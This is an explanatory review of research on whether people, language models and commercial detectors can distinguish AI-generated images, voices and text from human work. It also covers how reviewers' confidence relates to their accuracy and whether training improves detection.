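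The researchers then labelled the faults in the 218 images that people had judged correctly less than 80% of the time. Average accuracy was similar for images with anatomical (65.0%), stylistic (64.9%) and functional (64.1%) faults. But functional faults took longer to find. When viewing time increased from one second to unlimited, accuracy improved by 18% for images with functional faults and by 11% for each of the other two types. Functional faults are often outside the picture's main subject, and noticing them requires some familiarity with the object.

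Participants wrote 34,675 comments explaining why an image seemed AI-generated. Of these, 61% mentioned anatomy and 21% mentioned functional faults. But functional faults were the most common type in the labelled images, appearing in 58.7% of them, while anatomical faults appeared in 51.4%. The comparison is rough, because GPT-3.5 sorted the comments and they also covered easier images, but it suggests that people were checking hands and faces when the evidence was often elsewhere, such as in a shirt collar or a tennis racket.

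### Photographs as legal evidence

Customers, insurers and courts often rely on photographs of objects rather than people. For *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in small disputes, such as pictures of damaged cars, spoiled food and delivered parcels. GPT-4o described each photograph, and six image generators each made a picture from every description. The researchers used the first valid picture instead of choosing among several attempts.

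Each of 136 lay people judged ten real and ten AI-generated images. Excluding "unsure" answers, they were right 64.8% of the time. They wrongly flagged 35.8% of the real photographs, which is the baseline for comparing the hit rates in the table. The accuracy column assumes an even mix of real photographs and images from the given generator.

| Generator | AI-generated images flagged | Accuracy | d′ |
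|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% | 79% | 1.84 |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1% | 74% | 1.32 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62.4% | 63% | 0.68 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5% | 58% | 0.43 |
| Flux-2-Max | 51.0% | 58% | 0.39 |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 48.5% | 56% | 0.33 |

People could still weakly distinguish the last two generators' images from real photographs, since they flagged about half of the generated images but only about a third of the photographs. Tan and colleagues describe performance on those generators as indistinguishable from chance because of the first figure. The same confusion appears in Razak's *Distinguishing Human From Machine* (2026), a small study in which 33 high-school art students judged 12 works. The students recognised exactly half of the AI-generated works, which Razak equates with random guessing, but their overall accuracy of 59.8% implies that they flagged only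 about 30% of the human-made ones.

The six generators were all in use at the same time, yet their hit rates differ by up to 44.5 percentage points. This gap is more than twice the 17-point drop between early Midjourney and recent models in Das's comparison, so an average for "recent models" depends heavily on which models it includes. Even so, the strongest generators were the hardest to recognise. Tan and colleagues cite a similar result for landscapes, architecture and interiors from *What you see is not what you get anymore* by Högemann, Betke and Thomas.

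People's readiness to flag an image also depended on its subject. They flagged 51.3% of real receipts and 70.9% of fake ones, compared with 31.2% of real photographs of damaged electronics and 56.9% of fake ones. The d′ values are about 0.5 for receipts and 0.7 for electronics, so the results differed mainly in response bias. People were more likely to reject a real receipt than to accept a fake one, but the reverse was true for electronics.

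In Tan and colleagues' study, people were right 72.0% of the time in the fastest fifth of their answers and 60.6% in the slowest fifth. This doesn't show that looking longer reduces accuracy, because the study let participants, who probably spent longest on the images they found hardest, decide how long to look. Kamali and colleagues set the viewing time at random, so their finding that more time helps is better evidence.

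### Hand-picked images

When researchers show people only the most convincing AI-generated images, they measure their own selection as well as the generator's ability. To test how much this matters, Kamali and colleagues took 39 of the images they had chosen, ran each image's prompt at least 11 more times and kept every result. The chosen images were harder to recognise as AI-generated than 84% of the 482 new ones. The effect was largest for the most deceptive images. For chosen images that people had recognised only 30% to 50% of the time, recognition of the unselected counterparts was 31 percentage points higher. For chosen images that people had recognised more than 80% of the time, the difference was four points.

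An effect of that size can look like technical progress if someone compares an older study of ordinary output with a newer study of hand-picked output. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) found that 165 people were 53.8% accurate, close to the 54% in Das's comparison. Pavão had run each prompt through Midjourney v7 several times and kept the most realistic portraits. In Tan and colleagues' study, published a year later, people were 11 points more accurate on unselected pictures, although the difference in subject matter may also have contributed.

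Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* also used a selective set of images, choosing prestigious human works and leaving out AI images with garbled text or misshapen hands. The median score was 60%, and the blogger warned that the test did not represent a world in which many AI images have such errors.

Pavão defends using hand-picked images by arguing that people who share AI-generated portraits also choose their best attempts. This is a good reason to use such images when studying deception on social media, but results for unselected images are a better guide to how a reviewer would do when given everything a generator produces.

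Experiments with different images and participants show no steady decline in accuracy from year to year. In *Seeing is not always believing* (2023), people mistook 44.2% of AI-generated images for real ones and recognised 66.9% of real photographs. In *Can consumers spot AI and real photos in 2024?*, a survey by the market-research company Conjointly, people recognised 48% of the AI-generated images and 51% of the real photographs, both lower than in the company's 2023 survey. The table compares these results with the others.

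| Source | Images | AI-generated images flagged | Real or human-made images flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Seeing is not always believing*, 2023 | Varied | 55.8% | 33.1% | 0.58 |
| Conjointly, 2024 | Everyday scenes and people | 48% | 49% | −0.03 |
| Kamali and colleagues, 2025 | People, hand-picked | 76% | 26% | 1.35 |
| Pavão, 2025 | Portraits, hand-picked | 51.8% | 44.2% | 0.19 |
| Tan and colleagues, 2026 | Legal evidence, unselected | 65.4% | 35.8% | 0.76 |
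| Razak, 2026 | Art | 50% | 30% | 0.52 |

The 2023 participants did slightly worse than those in the 2026 legal-evidence experiment. As with text, differences between experiments are large enough to hide a trend. In each experiment, people rejected at least a quarter of the genuine images.

### Voices, video and music

The change seems to have been quick for voices. Kamali and colleagues cite research from 2020 in which listeners rated synthetic speech lower in quality and clarity than human speech, and later work in which people could not tell 20-second AI-generated recordings from real ones.

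Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid tested cloned voices, which imitate a particular person. According to Indicator, a publication about online deception, they used ElevenLabs's commercial service to clone 220 speakers. Listeners judged a real voice and its clone to be the same person almost 80% of the time, only slightly less often than they matched two real clips of one speaker. When asked whether a recording was synthetic, they correctly flagged about 60% of the fakes. A listener may therefore think a clone sounds exactly like a colleague and still suspect that a machine produced it.

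People remained able to spot fake video for longer. Kamali and colleagues report that people did much better than guessing at recognising video deepfakes, in which software typically replaces or alters a person's face. They suggest that people's skill at following facial movements may help. The research they cite predates the video generators of late 2025 and 2026, so it can't show whether people still do better than guessing.

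None of these experiments tested music, though Pavão mentions music and video as possible extensions of the portrait quiz. The results for speech are a poor guide to music, because listeners know how a human voice sounds in conversation, while much recorded music is already electronic or heavily processed.

### Why the media reached chance at different times

By 2020, readers could hardly tell GPT-3's text from human writing. Synthetic faces were the next to become hard to detect. Kamali and colleagues cite work, including a 2022 study by Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid, showing that people could not distinguish photographs of faces from those made by generative adversarial networks (GANs). In these older image generators, one network learns to produce images that another cannot tell from real ones. People even rated the synthetic faces as more trustworthy. In 2024, however, people could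 still recognise most AI-generated pictures of people in wider scenes. Their accuracy on ordinary images fell close to chance only with the strongest generators of 2025 and 2026.

The most likely explanation is that people recognised AI-generated images largely by physical faults, which developers could remove one by one. A group at a table is harder to generate convincingly than a tightly framed portrait because it has more hands, objects and shadows, any of which can contain a visible fault. Video adds movement, which has to stay consistent from one frame to the next.

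To make such repairs, Kamali and colleagues used one tool to hold a pose steady, others to add wrinkles and the look of a phone camera, and a further step to regenerate faulty hands and faces. Commercial developers have since built much of this improvement into their models. An expert quoted in CBS News' *Can you spot an AI image?* (2026) said that distorted fingers, unnatural eyes and other obvious flaws had largely disappeared.

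The Microsoft quiz provides some support for this explanation. According to the technology site TechSpot, the most convincing fakes included GAN faces in profile, although GANs were already an old technique. Another deceptive kind used inpainting, in which a generator replaces part of a real photograph. Both limit how much the generator has to get right, which seems to have mattered more than how new the technology was.

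AI images had visible errors such as six-fingered hands, but the cues in AI text were mostly habits of length, tone and vocabulary, which a new model or a different prompt could change at once. This may be why people's accuracy at detecting AI text fell to chance in a single generation of models and has since moved in both directions, while their accuracy on images fell over several years.

AI-generated images can contain faults that viewers overlook. Macdonald (2026), in *Six features can help you spot AI-generated faces*, reports that training people to look at the right features nearly doubled their accuracy. Synthetic faces therefore still contain usable evidence, even though they were among the first images to fool people.

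## Who can still tell, and can it be learned?

Most people do little better than guess when they judge whether AI wrote a text, but some readers are almost always right. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked five people who often use language models for writing to judge 300 English non-fiction articles, half of them AI-written. The five sometimes disagreed, but their majority vote was wrong on only one article (*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*).

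### Readers who know how AI writes

The articles came in five batches of 60. Half were from publications such as the New York Times and National Geographic, and a language model wrote a counterpart to each with the same title and subtitle and a similar length. Russell and colleagues first gave five freelancers of varied backgrounds a batch in which GPT-4o had written the AI articles. One of the freelancers, who edited AI-generated text every day, was right almost every time, so the researchers recruited four more people with similar experience.

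On that batch, the five experienced readers flagged 92.7% of the AI articles and 3.3% of the human ones, a d′ of about 3.3. The other four freelancers either did not use language models or did not use them for writing. They flagged 56.7% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones, a d′ of about 0.1, yet were nearly as confident as the experienced readers. Both groups read the same articles, so the inexperienced readers failed to use evidence that was available to them, which Zhao and colleagues would call a failure of readout.

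Nine people are a small sample, and the experiment does not prove that using language models makes people better at recognising the models' writing. People who are good at noticing style may be more likely to take editing work in the first place. But none of the experienced readers were trained for the task or told which articles they had got wrong.

The readers explained every verdict in a paragraph. The table shows what the experienced readers mentioned most often.

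| Cue | Share of explanations | What the readers associated with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53.1% | Overused words such as "crucial" and "testament" |
| Sentence structure | 35.9% | Predictable patterns, such as always listing three items |
| Grammar and punctuation | 24.8% | Faultless grammar, with few dashes or ellipses |
| Originality | 23.7% | Safe writing without surprises or humour |
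| Quotations | 22.3% | Speakers who all sound formal and alike |
| Clarity | 19.5% | Too much explanation and irrelevant detail |

Inexperienced readers looked at some of the same features but often misread them. They treated any fancy word as a sign of AI, whereas experienced readers knew which words models overused. Inexperienced readers also expected people to write more grammatically than machines, and they attributed neutral writing to AI, which led them to flag many human articles as AI-generated.

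In later batches, Russell and colleagues tried to disguise the AI articles. Paraphrasing GPT-4o's articles made almost no difference, and the majority of the five readers was right about all 60 articles. For a harder test, the researchers paid the readers to list the clues they looked for, compiled the answers into a guidebook, and told o1-Pro, the newest model in the experiment, to write articles that would fool someone following the guidebook. The majority was again right about all 60 articles in this "humanized" batch, though the readers felt less sure. The only article that fooled the majority came from o1-Pro without those instructions.

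One of the five readers flagged between 87% and 100% of the AI articles in the first three batches, but only 17% of o1-Pro's ordinary articles and none of its humanized ones. The reader took contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-Pro used both. The panel as a whole stayed accurate because its members relied on different clues. One noticed names that models often give people, another looked for unnatural quotations, and another judged how well the article flowed.

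These results stop at o1-Pro, so they do not show how well experienced readers can recognise writing by the models of late 2026.

### Training people to recognise AI-generated faces

Experience with AI writing takes time to build, but researchers have taught people in under an hour to recognise AI-generated faces. Macdonald's report that training nearly doubled accuracy is based on a study by Dawel, George and colleagues (2026), *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*. They describe its method in more detail in an article for The Conversation, *People can learn to spot AI faces*.

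The 45 participants at the Australian National University rated about 100 faces on six qualities. On average, AI faces score higher than human faces on three of them (symmetry, proportionality and attractiveness) and lower on the other three (distinctiveness, memorability and expressiveness). The researchers told participants which faces were AI-generated but not how the qualities differed, so participants had to work that out from the examples.

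Participants were tested before and after the training on faces that the training did not use. In one test, they had to pick out the AI face from a set of one AI face and two human faces, so guessing would give 33%. Average accuracy rose from 40% to 80%, every participant improved, and several came close to 100%. The signal detection measure d′, which tracks how well people tell the two kinds of face apart, rose from about 0.2 to about 1.65. If participants had judged one face at a time, with half of the faces AI-generated, the same rise in d′ would take accuracy from about 55% to about 80%. The gain is large, but accuracy doubled partly because of the three-face format.

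Dawel and colleagues also ruled out practice as the cause of the gain by running a control study in which people took the test twice. A laboratory in Canada repeated the training with equally strong results, and the training worked as well online as in person.

Dawel and colleagues had not yet established how long the benefit lasts or whether it carries over to other image generators. All their AI faces came from a single GAN, StyleGAN3. The photographic experiments showed that newer kinds of generator can produce whole scenes that people struggle to recognise as AI-generated.

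A British team has some evidence on how long the effects of such training last. Its 15-to-20-minute programme, DISCERN-AI, combines practice on examples with direct instruction about which features help. According to the University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026), the programme teaches people that a well-proportioned, familiar-looking face is more likely to be AI-generated, and to ignore smooth skin and smiles. *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* reports four experiments with 661 people. Untrained participants scored below chance because they judged AI faces to be real more often than they judged real faces to be real. Trained participants scored above chance, and still did so 20 days later after a shortened version of the training.

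The Southampton training raised hit rates and lowered false alarms, so it did more than make people suspicious. But computer models using the same cues reached 94% accuracy, higher than the trained participants, so people still weren't using all the available information. The AI faces in this study, too, came from a single generator, StyleGAN2.

Lessons about visible flaws seem to help less. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* studied typical observers and super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at recognising faces. According to Particle.news' *Five-Minute Training Improves Detection of AI-Generated Faces, Study Finds*, a five-minute lesson on flaws such as irregular hair and odd teeth raised the share of AI faces that typical participants identified from 31% to 51%, and the share that super-recognisers identified from 41% to 64%.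 Greater suspicion alone could explain some of that rise, and the results can't safely be compared directly with those of the longer training because the tests were different.

### Why learned cues expire

A cue is useful only while it is more common in one kind of material than in the other. When a reader sees a feature, the odds that AI made the item change by

share of AI items with the feature ÷ share of human items with it

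Russell and colleagues found the name Emily or Sarah in 63% of GPT-4o's articles. If 2% of comparable human articles contained either name, finding one would multiply the odds of AI authorship by about 32. But o1-Pro preferred the names of real people. If only 2% of its articles contained either name, finding one would not change the odds.

If a new model uses a feature less often than people do, that feature becomes a misleading cue. This happened to the reader who relied on informality. Punctuation cues have also changed. The experienced readers of 2025 associated AI with a lack of dashes, but by late 2026 strong language models were citing dashes with spaces around them as a mark of Claude's writing. A reader who still followed the old rule would take those dashes as evidence of a human author.

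Developers can cause such changes unintentionally whenever they train a new model, and users can cause them with a prompt. Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* similarly notes that a software update can remove a familiar glitch from images. A cue's value also depends on how people write. When the experienced readers wrongly flagged human articles, it was often because the author had used words such as "delve" and "crucial". If more people adopt the vocabulary of chatbots, those words will become less useful as cues even if the chatbots never change.

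Dawel and colleagues argue that their cues may last longer because they reflect how image generators work. Miller et al. (2023) offer an explanation in *AI Hyperrealism*: average features are already overrepresented in the photographs used to train a generator, and the generator may exaggerate this by favouring the most common patterns. Fixing errors such as malformed ears would not remove that tendency.

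The argument is reasonable, but a fraudster doesn't have to use a typical output. They could generate a hundred faces and choose the most memorable one, much as Pavão chose the most realistic portraits. Developers could also train a generator to produce more unusual faces. The six qualities may therefore remain useful for longer than particular glitches, but still fail to expose fakes made by someone who knows about them.

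### Language models can still recognise AI writing

AI writing is still distinguishable from human writing. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) shows that language models can tell the two apart and have quickly become better at it. The researchers gave 72 models, released between July 2024 and November 2026, one document at a time and no access to the web or other tools. Average accuracy at judging who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2.

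The 860 documents included news, fiction, student essays and peer reviews. Desai and colleagues separated a document's prose (its wording) from its ideas (what the author decided to say, such as the claims, events and organisation). A person or a model can supply either, which gives four kinds of document, and the sample included all four.

| Ideas | Prose | Documents | Claude Fable 5.2 right about the prose |
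|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 229 | 100% |
| AI | Human | 50 | 100% |
| AI | AI | 287 | 96.5% |
| Human | AI | 294 | 81.2% |

The 94% gives each row equal weight, so the 50 documents with AI ideas and human prose count as much as the 294 in the last row. All 50 are short stories, so the results for them may not apply to reports or essays.

The result for human ideas in AI prose is weaker partly because Desai and colleagues count a text as AI prose if a model has edited it at all. In one of their source collections, the lightest edits change a median of only 2% of the words. A detector that calls such a text human is counted as wrong, though many readers would agree with the detector. For edited documents, asking how much AI contributed makes more sense than asking whether AI wrote them.

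Content can also mislead detectors. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes cited a date from before the era of language models as proof that a person wrote the document. When it did this on texts with human ideas and AI prose, its accuracy fell from 80% to 35%.

False alarms were very rare. Fable 5.2 was too expensive to run on the full collection, but several other models judged 9,687 English documents by human authors. Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged one of them, and Opus 5.5 flagged about 0.1%. Opus 5.5 flagged 93% of the AI prose, so a flag from it multiplies the odds that AI wrote a text by roughly 900. A flag from reviewer A in the earlier examples multiplies them by 2.3.

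Memory of the test material is unlikely to explain these results, because accuracy was at most 3.4% lower on 200 stories from after the detectors' training data ended than on the older fiction. Fable 5.2 could recognise machine writing in general, but it could rarely identify the newest models. It named the exact model behind 64% of texts from three models released before mid-2025, but behind only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026.

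Pangram Labs, whose commercial detector the study uses for comparison, has ties to the research. Its employee Bradley Emi is one of the authors, he and co-author Jenna Russell also worked on Pangram's technical report, and the company gave the team free credits. The main finding hardly favours Pangram, since general-purpose models matched it and GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with Pangram's $376. The connection matters more in a test on 1,000 recent news articles, where the researchers treated Pangram's verdicts as the correct answers. The leading models agreed with Pangram on 93% to 98% of those articles, but this is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement with known authorship.

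### Commercial detectors

Jabarian and Imas, who declared no financial conflicts of interest, tested Pangram and three other detectors in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025). They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including reviews, news, novels and résumés, and had four language models write a counterpart to each. The table shows the results when a detector flags any passage it scores at 0.5 or higher on a 0-to-1 scale. The last column gives the range across the four language models.

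| Detector | Human passages flagged | AI passages missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.3% to 2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7% to 37.3% |
| RoBERTa (open-source) | 95.0% | 0.5% to 1.8% |

RoBERTa missed very little AI text because it flagged nearly everything as AI-written, so its results were almost worthless. Its developers had trained it on text from GPT-2, and it was unreliable on text from newer models, which shows that cues can stop working for software as well as for people.

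Jabarian and Imas also passed the AI passages through StealthGPT, a commercial tool that rewrites text to evade detectors. Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages, but GPTZero missed about half or more in most categories. Jabarian and Imas expect detectors and evasion tools to keep overtaking each other, and recommend regular public audits.

AI text can also evade detection by imitating a particular writer. Epoch AI tested the detectors Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on human writing, AI text from a basic prompt, and AI text that imitated a named author. All three caught nearly all the text from basic prompts but missed imitations far more often, according to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*. Scientific writing was the hardest to flag correctly. The evidence that AI writing remains recognisable is therefore strongest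 for undisguised text.

The main problem with such text is that most readers cannot pick out the clues to whether AI wrote it. Experience seems to help, and software can detect AI text at low cost. An organisation that only wants to know whether AI wrote something therefore has better options than asking an untrained employee.

### Recognising AI writing does not mean recognising errors

Knowing that AI wrote a document helps a reader estimate the chance that it is faulty only if AI and human documents have different fault rates. Suppose half of an organisation's documents are AI-written, and that 8% of those are faulty, compared with 2% of the human ones. A perfect detector of AI writing would raise the estimated chance of a fault from 5% to 8% for each document it flagged. That estimate would be the same for every AI-written document, so it wouldn't help the reader tell which of them were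 faulty.

The experienced readers in Russell and colleagues' experiment show how separate recognizing AI writing and checking its accuracy can be. As a panel, they correctly judged whether a person or an AI wrote 299 articles, relying mostly on wording and style, which can be the same in a true article and a false one. The researchers did not examine factual accuracy because it did not seem to be an important cue for these readers, who were judging articles on a wide range of subjects.

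Quotations are a partial exception. The readers became suspicious when every speaker in an article sounded alike, and a quotation invented by a model is both a sign of AI writing and an error. But a real press officer can sound just as stilted, and invented quotations can sound natural, so a reviewer has to check the source to find out whether someone said the words.

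## How does confidence behave when accuracy falls?

When AI output becomes harder to recognise, people's confidence usually falls much less than their accuracy, and sometimes not at all. In Russell and colleagues' experiment, for example, the inexperienced readers could barely tell AI articles from human ones, yet they were nearly as confident as the readers who were almost always right.

Confidence can be too high on average, which is overconfidence. It can also fail to distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones, which is poor resolution. A simple measure of resolution is

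resolution = average confidence when right − average confidence when wrong

Overconfidence can appear without any change in the reviewer. Suppose a reviewer is 70% confident on average and is right 70% of the time. If their accuracy falls to 54% on a new model's output and their confidence stays at 70%, their overconfidence rises from 0 to 16 percentage points.

An overconfident reviewer's ratings may still be useful. Suppose the reviewer gives half the verdicts at 80% confidence and half at 60%, but is right on only 58% of the first group and 50% of the second. Both ratings are too high, but a manager who knew the true rates could trust the 80% verdicts a little more. If the reviewer were right 54% of the time at both levels, the ratings would have no resolution, and no correction could make them useful.

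### Confidence across model generations

Clark and colleagues used the same test to measure readers' accuracy and confidence on text from GPT-2 and GPT-3. Readers rated each text as "definitely" or "possibly" human or machine-written. Accuracy was eight points lower for GPT-3, but the share of "definitely" answers only fell from about 51% to 50%. For news articles, that share rose by a point while accuracy fell from 57% to 51%.

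Different people read the two models' texts, so nobody saw the task get harder. They answered in words such as "definitely" rather than in percentages, so their overconfidence can't be calculated exactly.

Readers in the GPT-3 experiments seem to have sometimes noticed the difficulty. For articles of around 500 words, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that "I don't know" answers rose from 2.7% for the deliberately bad model to 10.6% for the largest GPT-3. But wrong answers rose much more, with the figures implying about 310 more errors per 1,000 judgements, compared with about 80 more "I don't know" answers.

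Högemann and colleagues tested people on images from two versions of the image generator Playground. People recognised 82.7% of the version 2 images as AI-generated but only 68.3% of the version 2.5 images, a drop of 14 points, while their average confidence fell by less than 5 points. The study used only five images from each version, so some of the difference may come from the particular images.

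These comparisons all involve models that are old by late-2026 standards. They show that confidence can be slow to fall when accuracy does, but not how confident people are when judging the output of current models.

### The hard–easy effect

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and less overconfident, or even underconfident, on easy ones. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff described this hard–easy effect in *Do those who know more also know more about how much they know?* (1977). The effect appears whenever confidence falls too little as questions get harder.

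In April 2025, Högemann and colleagues showed 104 German-speaking adults 50 images of landscapes, buildings and interiors. Half were real photographs, and the other half came from five image generators. For each image, participants answered "real" or "AI-generated" and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The table shows the results for the AI images.

| Generator | Images recognised as AI | Average confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
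|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 29.0% | 65.4 | +36 |
| Playground v2.5 | 68.3% | 66.7 | −2 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 74.2% | 69.0 | −5 |
| Playground v2 | 82.7% | 71.2 | −11 |
| Kolors | 86.7% | 71.2 | −16 |

Recognition accuracy varied by 58 points between generators, but confidence varied by only 6. For four of the five generators, average confidence was lower than accuracy, and Högemann and colleagues conclude that people were mostly underconfident. This is evidence that people don't always overrate their ability to spot AI images. FLUX.1-dev was the exception, because participants recognised fewer than a third of its images but were almost as confident as with the others.

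Two problems weaken the evidence for underconfidence, however. The table leaves out the real photographs, which participants recognised as real only 59% of the time. The confidence scale is also hard to compare with accuracy. Someone who guesses between two answers and reports a confidence of 0 will still be right half the time, and so will appear underconfident by 50 points.

In their study of legal evidence, Tan and colleagues dealt with this problem by treating the lowest point on their scale as a 50% chance of being right and the highest as 100%. Converting Högemann and colleagues' ratings the same way gives an average confidence of 83% to 86%, which would make participants overconfident for every generator except Kolors. Either reading may not match what participants meant by their ratings, so Högemann and colleagues' study is better evidence that confidence hardly changed with difficulty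 than that people were underconfident.

The limits of the confidence scale can also produce part of the hard–easy effect. On a scale from 50% to 100%, any error in confidence must be underconfidence for someone who is always right and overconfidence for someone who is right half the time.

Experience with AI did not make participants' confidence more accurate. Högemann and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. People who regularly used AI tools scored 0.272, and people who never used them scored 0.207, even though the regular users recognised slightly more images. Only 14 participants never used AI tools, so the difference may be due to chance. The overall score was 0.259, slightly worse than the 0.25 someone would get by reporting 50% every time.

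### Confident readers with almost no ability

People already overrated their ability to spot fakes before the current generation of AI tools. In *Fooled twice* (2021), Nils Köbis, Barbora Doležalová and Ivan Soraperra tested 210 people on deepfake videos. Participants could not reliably recognise the deepfakes but overestimated how well they had done. Neither a warning about the dangers of deepfakes nor a financial reward for accuracy improved their performance.

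In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap with product reviews. They took 25 real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products and had OpenAI's o1 write 25 fake ones, telling it to vary the length, use casual language and include occasional typos. Then 288 adults, recruited to reflect the UK population, judged whether each of the 50 reviews was real or fake and rated their confidence in each judgment.

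Readers were right 50.8% of the time. They flagged 35.8% of the fake reviews and 34.2% of the real ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.04, where 0 means no ability to tell the two apart. Their average confidence was 67 out of 100, so if the ratings are read as percentages, they were overconfident by 16 points. More confident readers were not significantly more accurate, and familiarity with language models predicted neither confidence nor accuracy.

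The readers consistently distrusted glowing reviews. They were better at catching fake reviews when the star rating was high, but they were also more likely to reject real ones. A five-star rating could therefore make a reader feel sure that a review was fake without making the judgment more accurate.

Confidence fell by an average of 0.065 points per review during the task, or about 3 points in total. Accuracy rose slightly over the same period, then levelled off at around 51.5%. Meng and colleagues suggest that readers, who got no feedback, developed some rough rules while becoming less certain of their judgement. Tiredness could also explain the fall in confidence. At 0.065 points per review, a reader would have to judge about 250 reviews before their confidence matched their accuracy.

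The Dunning–Kruger effect is a popular explanation for this kind of overconfidence. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), Justin Kruger and David Dunning gave people tests of humour, grammar and logic. On average, those in the bottom quarter outscored about 12% of participants but thought they had outscored about 62%. Kruger and Dunning argued that people who lack a skill also lack the knowledge to recognise their own mistakes.

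In *Unskilled, Unaware, or Both?* (2002), Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller offered a statistical explanation for why the lowest scorers overestimate themselves most. Most people rate themselves above average, whatever their ability. The lowest scorers have also had bad luck on average, so their scores understate their ability. These two effects produce much of the pattern, even if unskilled people judge their own ability as well as anyone else does.

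This effect can be strong, as an example using numbers from the fake-review experiment shows. If every reader had a 51% chance of being right about each of 50 reviews and was 67% confident, luck alone would give the bottom quarter an average score of about 42% and the top quarter about 60%. The bottom quarter would seem overconfident by 25 points and the top quarter by only 7, although all the readers had the same skill and self-knowledge.

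Luck alone would give these imaginary readers' scores a standard deviation of about 7 points. The real readers' scores had a standard deviation of 8 points, so most of the differences between them may also have been luck. This could be one reason the more confident readers did no better, since confidence can't predict luck. Researchers can reduce the problem by using one set of items to sort people by ability and another to measure their overconfidence.

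### When the surest answers are the least accurate

In *AI Hyperrealism*, Miller et al. found that the participants who made the most errors were also the most confident. The 124 participants judged AI-generated white faces to be human more often than they did real white faces. Luck can make low scorers seem more overconfident than high scorers, but it doesn't make them more confident, so it doesn't explain this result.

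People can be more confident when they are wrong if they rely on a misleading cue, such as taking good proportions as a sign that a face is real. The better proportioned a face is, the surer the viewer becomes and the more likely the viewer is to be wrong, so higher confidence predicts more errors.

*Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) showed that feedback can correct this. GPT-4o was given the first 500 words of Czech texts from many genres and continued each one. The 254 participants, all native Czech speakers and mostly young, each saw 17 pairs of passages about 100 words long, with one passage from the original text and one from GPT-4o's continuation. They tried to pick the human passage and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. In one condition, participants got their results only at the end. In the other, they were told after each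 pair whether they were right.

| | No immediate feedback | Immediate feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55.4% | 65.1% |
| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Change in the odds of being right for each extra point of confidence | −13% | +9% |

Accuracy was almost 10 percentage points higher with feedback, but average confidence was nearly the same. If 1 means a guess and 7 means certainty, as on Tan and colleagues' scale, both groups were about 77% confident. Feedback would then have reduced overconfidence from about 22 points to 12, entirely by raising accuracy.

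Feedback also changed which answers people felt sure about. Participants who got no feedback made the most errors when they chose the highest confidence level, where they were right less than half the time. Those who got feedback were much more accurate at that level. The positive link between confidence and accuracy in the feedback group was not statistically significant on its own (p = 0.086), but the difference between the two groups' estimates is about three times its standard error, which is good evidence that feedback changed the relationship.

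Participants without feedback seem to have trusted a false idea of how AI writes. They tended to assume the passage they found easier to read was the human one. Their odds of being right were almost eight times as high when this assumption held as when it didn't. Feedback reduced that ratio to about 3.4. Milička and colleagues also found that several people without feedback were consistently wrong, probably because they kept using a bad strategy. Nobody in the feedback group showed this pattern.

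The FLUX.1-dev images misled people in a similar way. Participants in Högemann and colleagues' study flagged 29% of these images as AI-generated, compared with about 41% of the real photographs, so the AI images looked more real to them than the photographs did. As confidence in a verdict on FLUX.1-dev rose, accuracy fell. Participants were more confident in a randomly chosen correct verdict on these images than in a randomly chosen wrong one only about 42% of the time, compared with 63% to 69% for the other generators. The FLUX.1-dev result comes from just five images, which the researchers had selected, so it shows that higher confidence can accompany lower accuracy but not how often it does.

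### Confidence that still helps

In other experiments, people were overconfident, but they were more often right when they were more confident. Tan and colleagues' participants were right about 30% of the time when they rated their confidence at 2 out of 7, and 82% of the time when they rated it at 7. Their confidence therefore had good resolution, meaning that it helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Their average rating of 5.18 corresponds to about 85% confidence, compared with an accuracy of 64.8%. Tan and colleagues describe this confidence as well calibrated, but an average gap of 20 points is large.

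Confidence can also predict accuracy for one kind of item but not another. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, interrogators who were more confident were more often right when their partner was an AI, but not when it was a person. Högemann and colleagues similarly found that confidence predicted accuracy better for AI images than for real photographs, where it was almost useless.

*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* compares AI models with 1,667 adults who judged the same kind of portraits. The adults were right 85% of the time, and those who rated themselves as more confident tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.38. Age may explain some of this, because accuracy fell from 88.5% for people in their twenties to 65.9% for people in their sixties. Because the correlation compares people with each other, it could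 help an organisation decide whom to ask, but not which of one person's verdicts need a second look.

### Sending doubtful cases to a second reviewer

Organisations that can't check everything twice may have a second reviewer check only the cases the first reviewer was unsure about. This works if those cases contain most of the errors. The earlier version of reviewer A is right 90% of the time on half the cases and reports guessing on the rest. Out of 1,000 verdicts, 300 are wrong. Sending the 500 guesses to the second reviewer would pass along 250 of those 300 errors.

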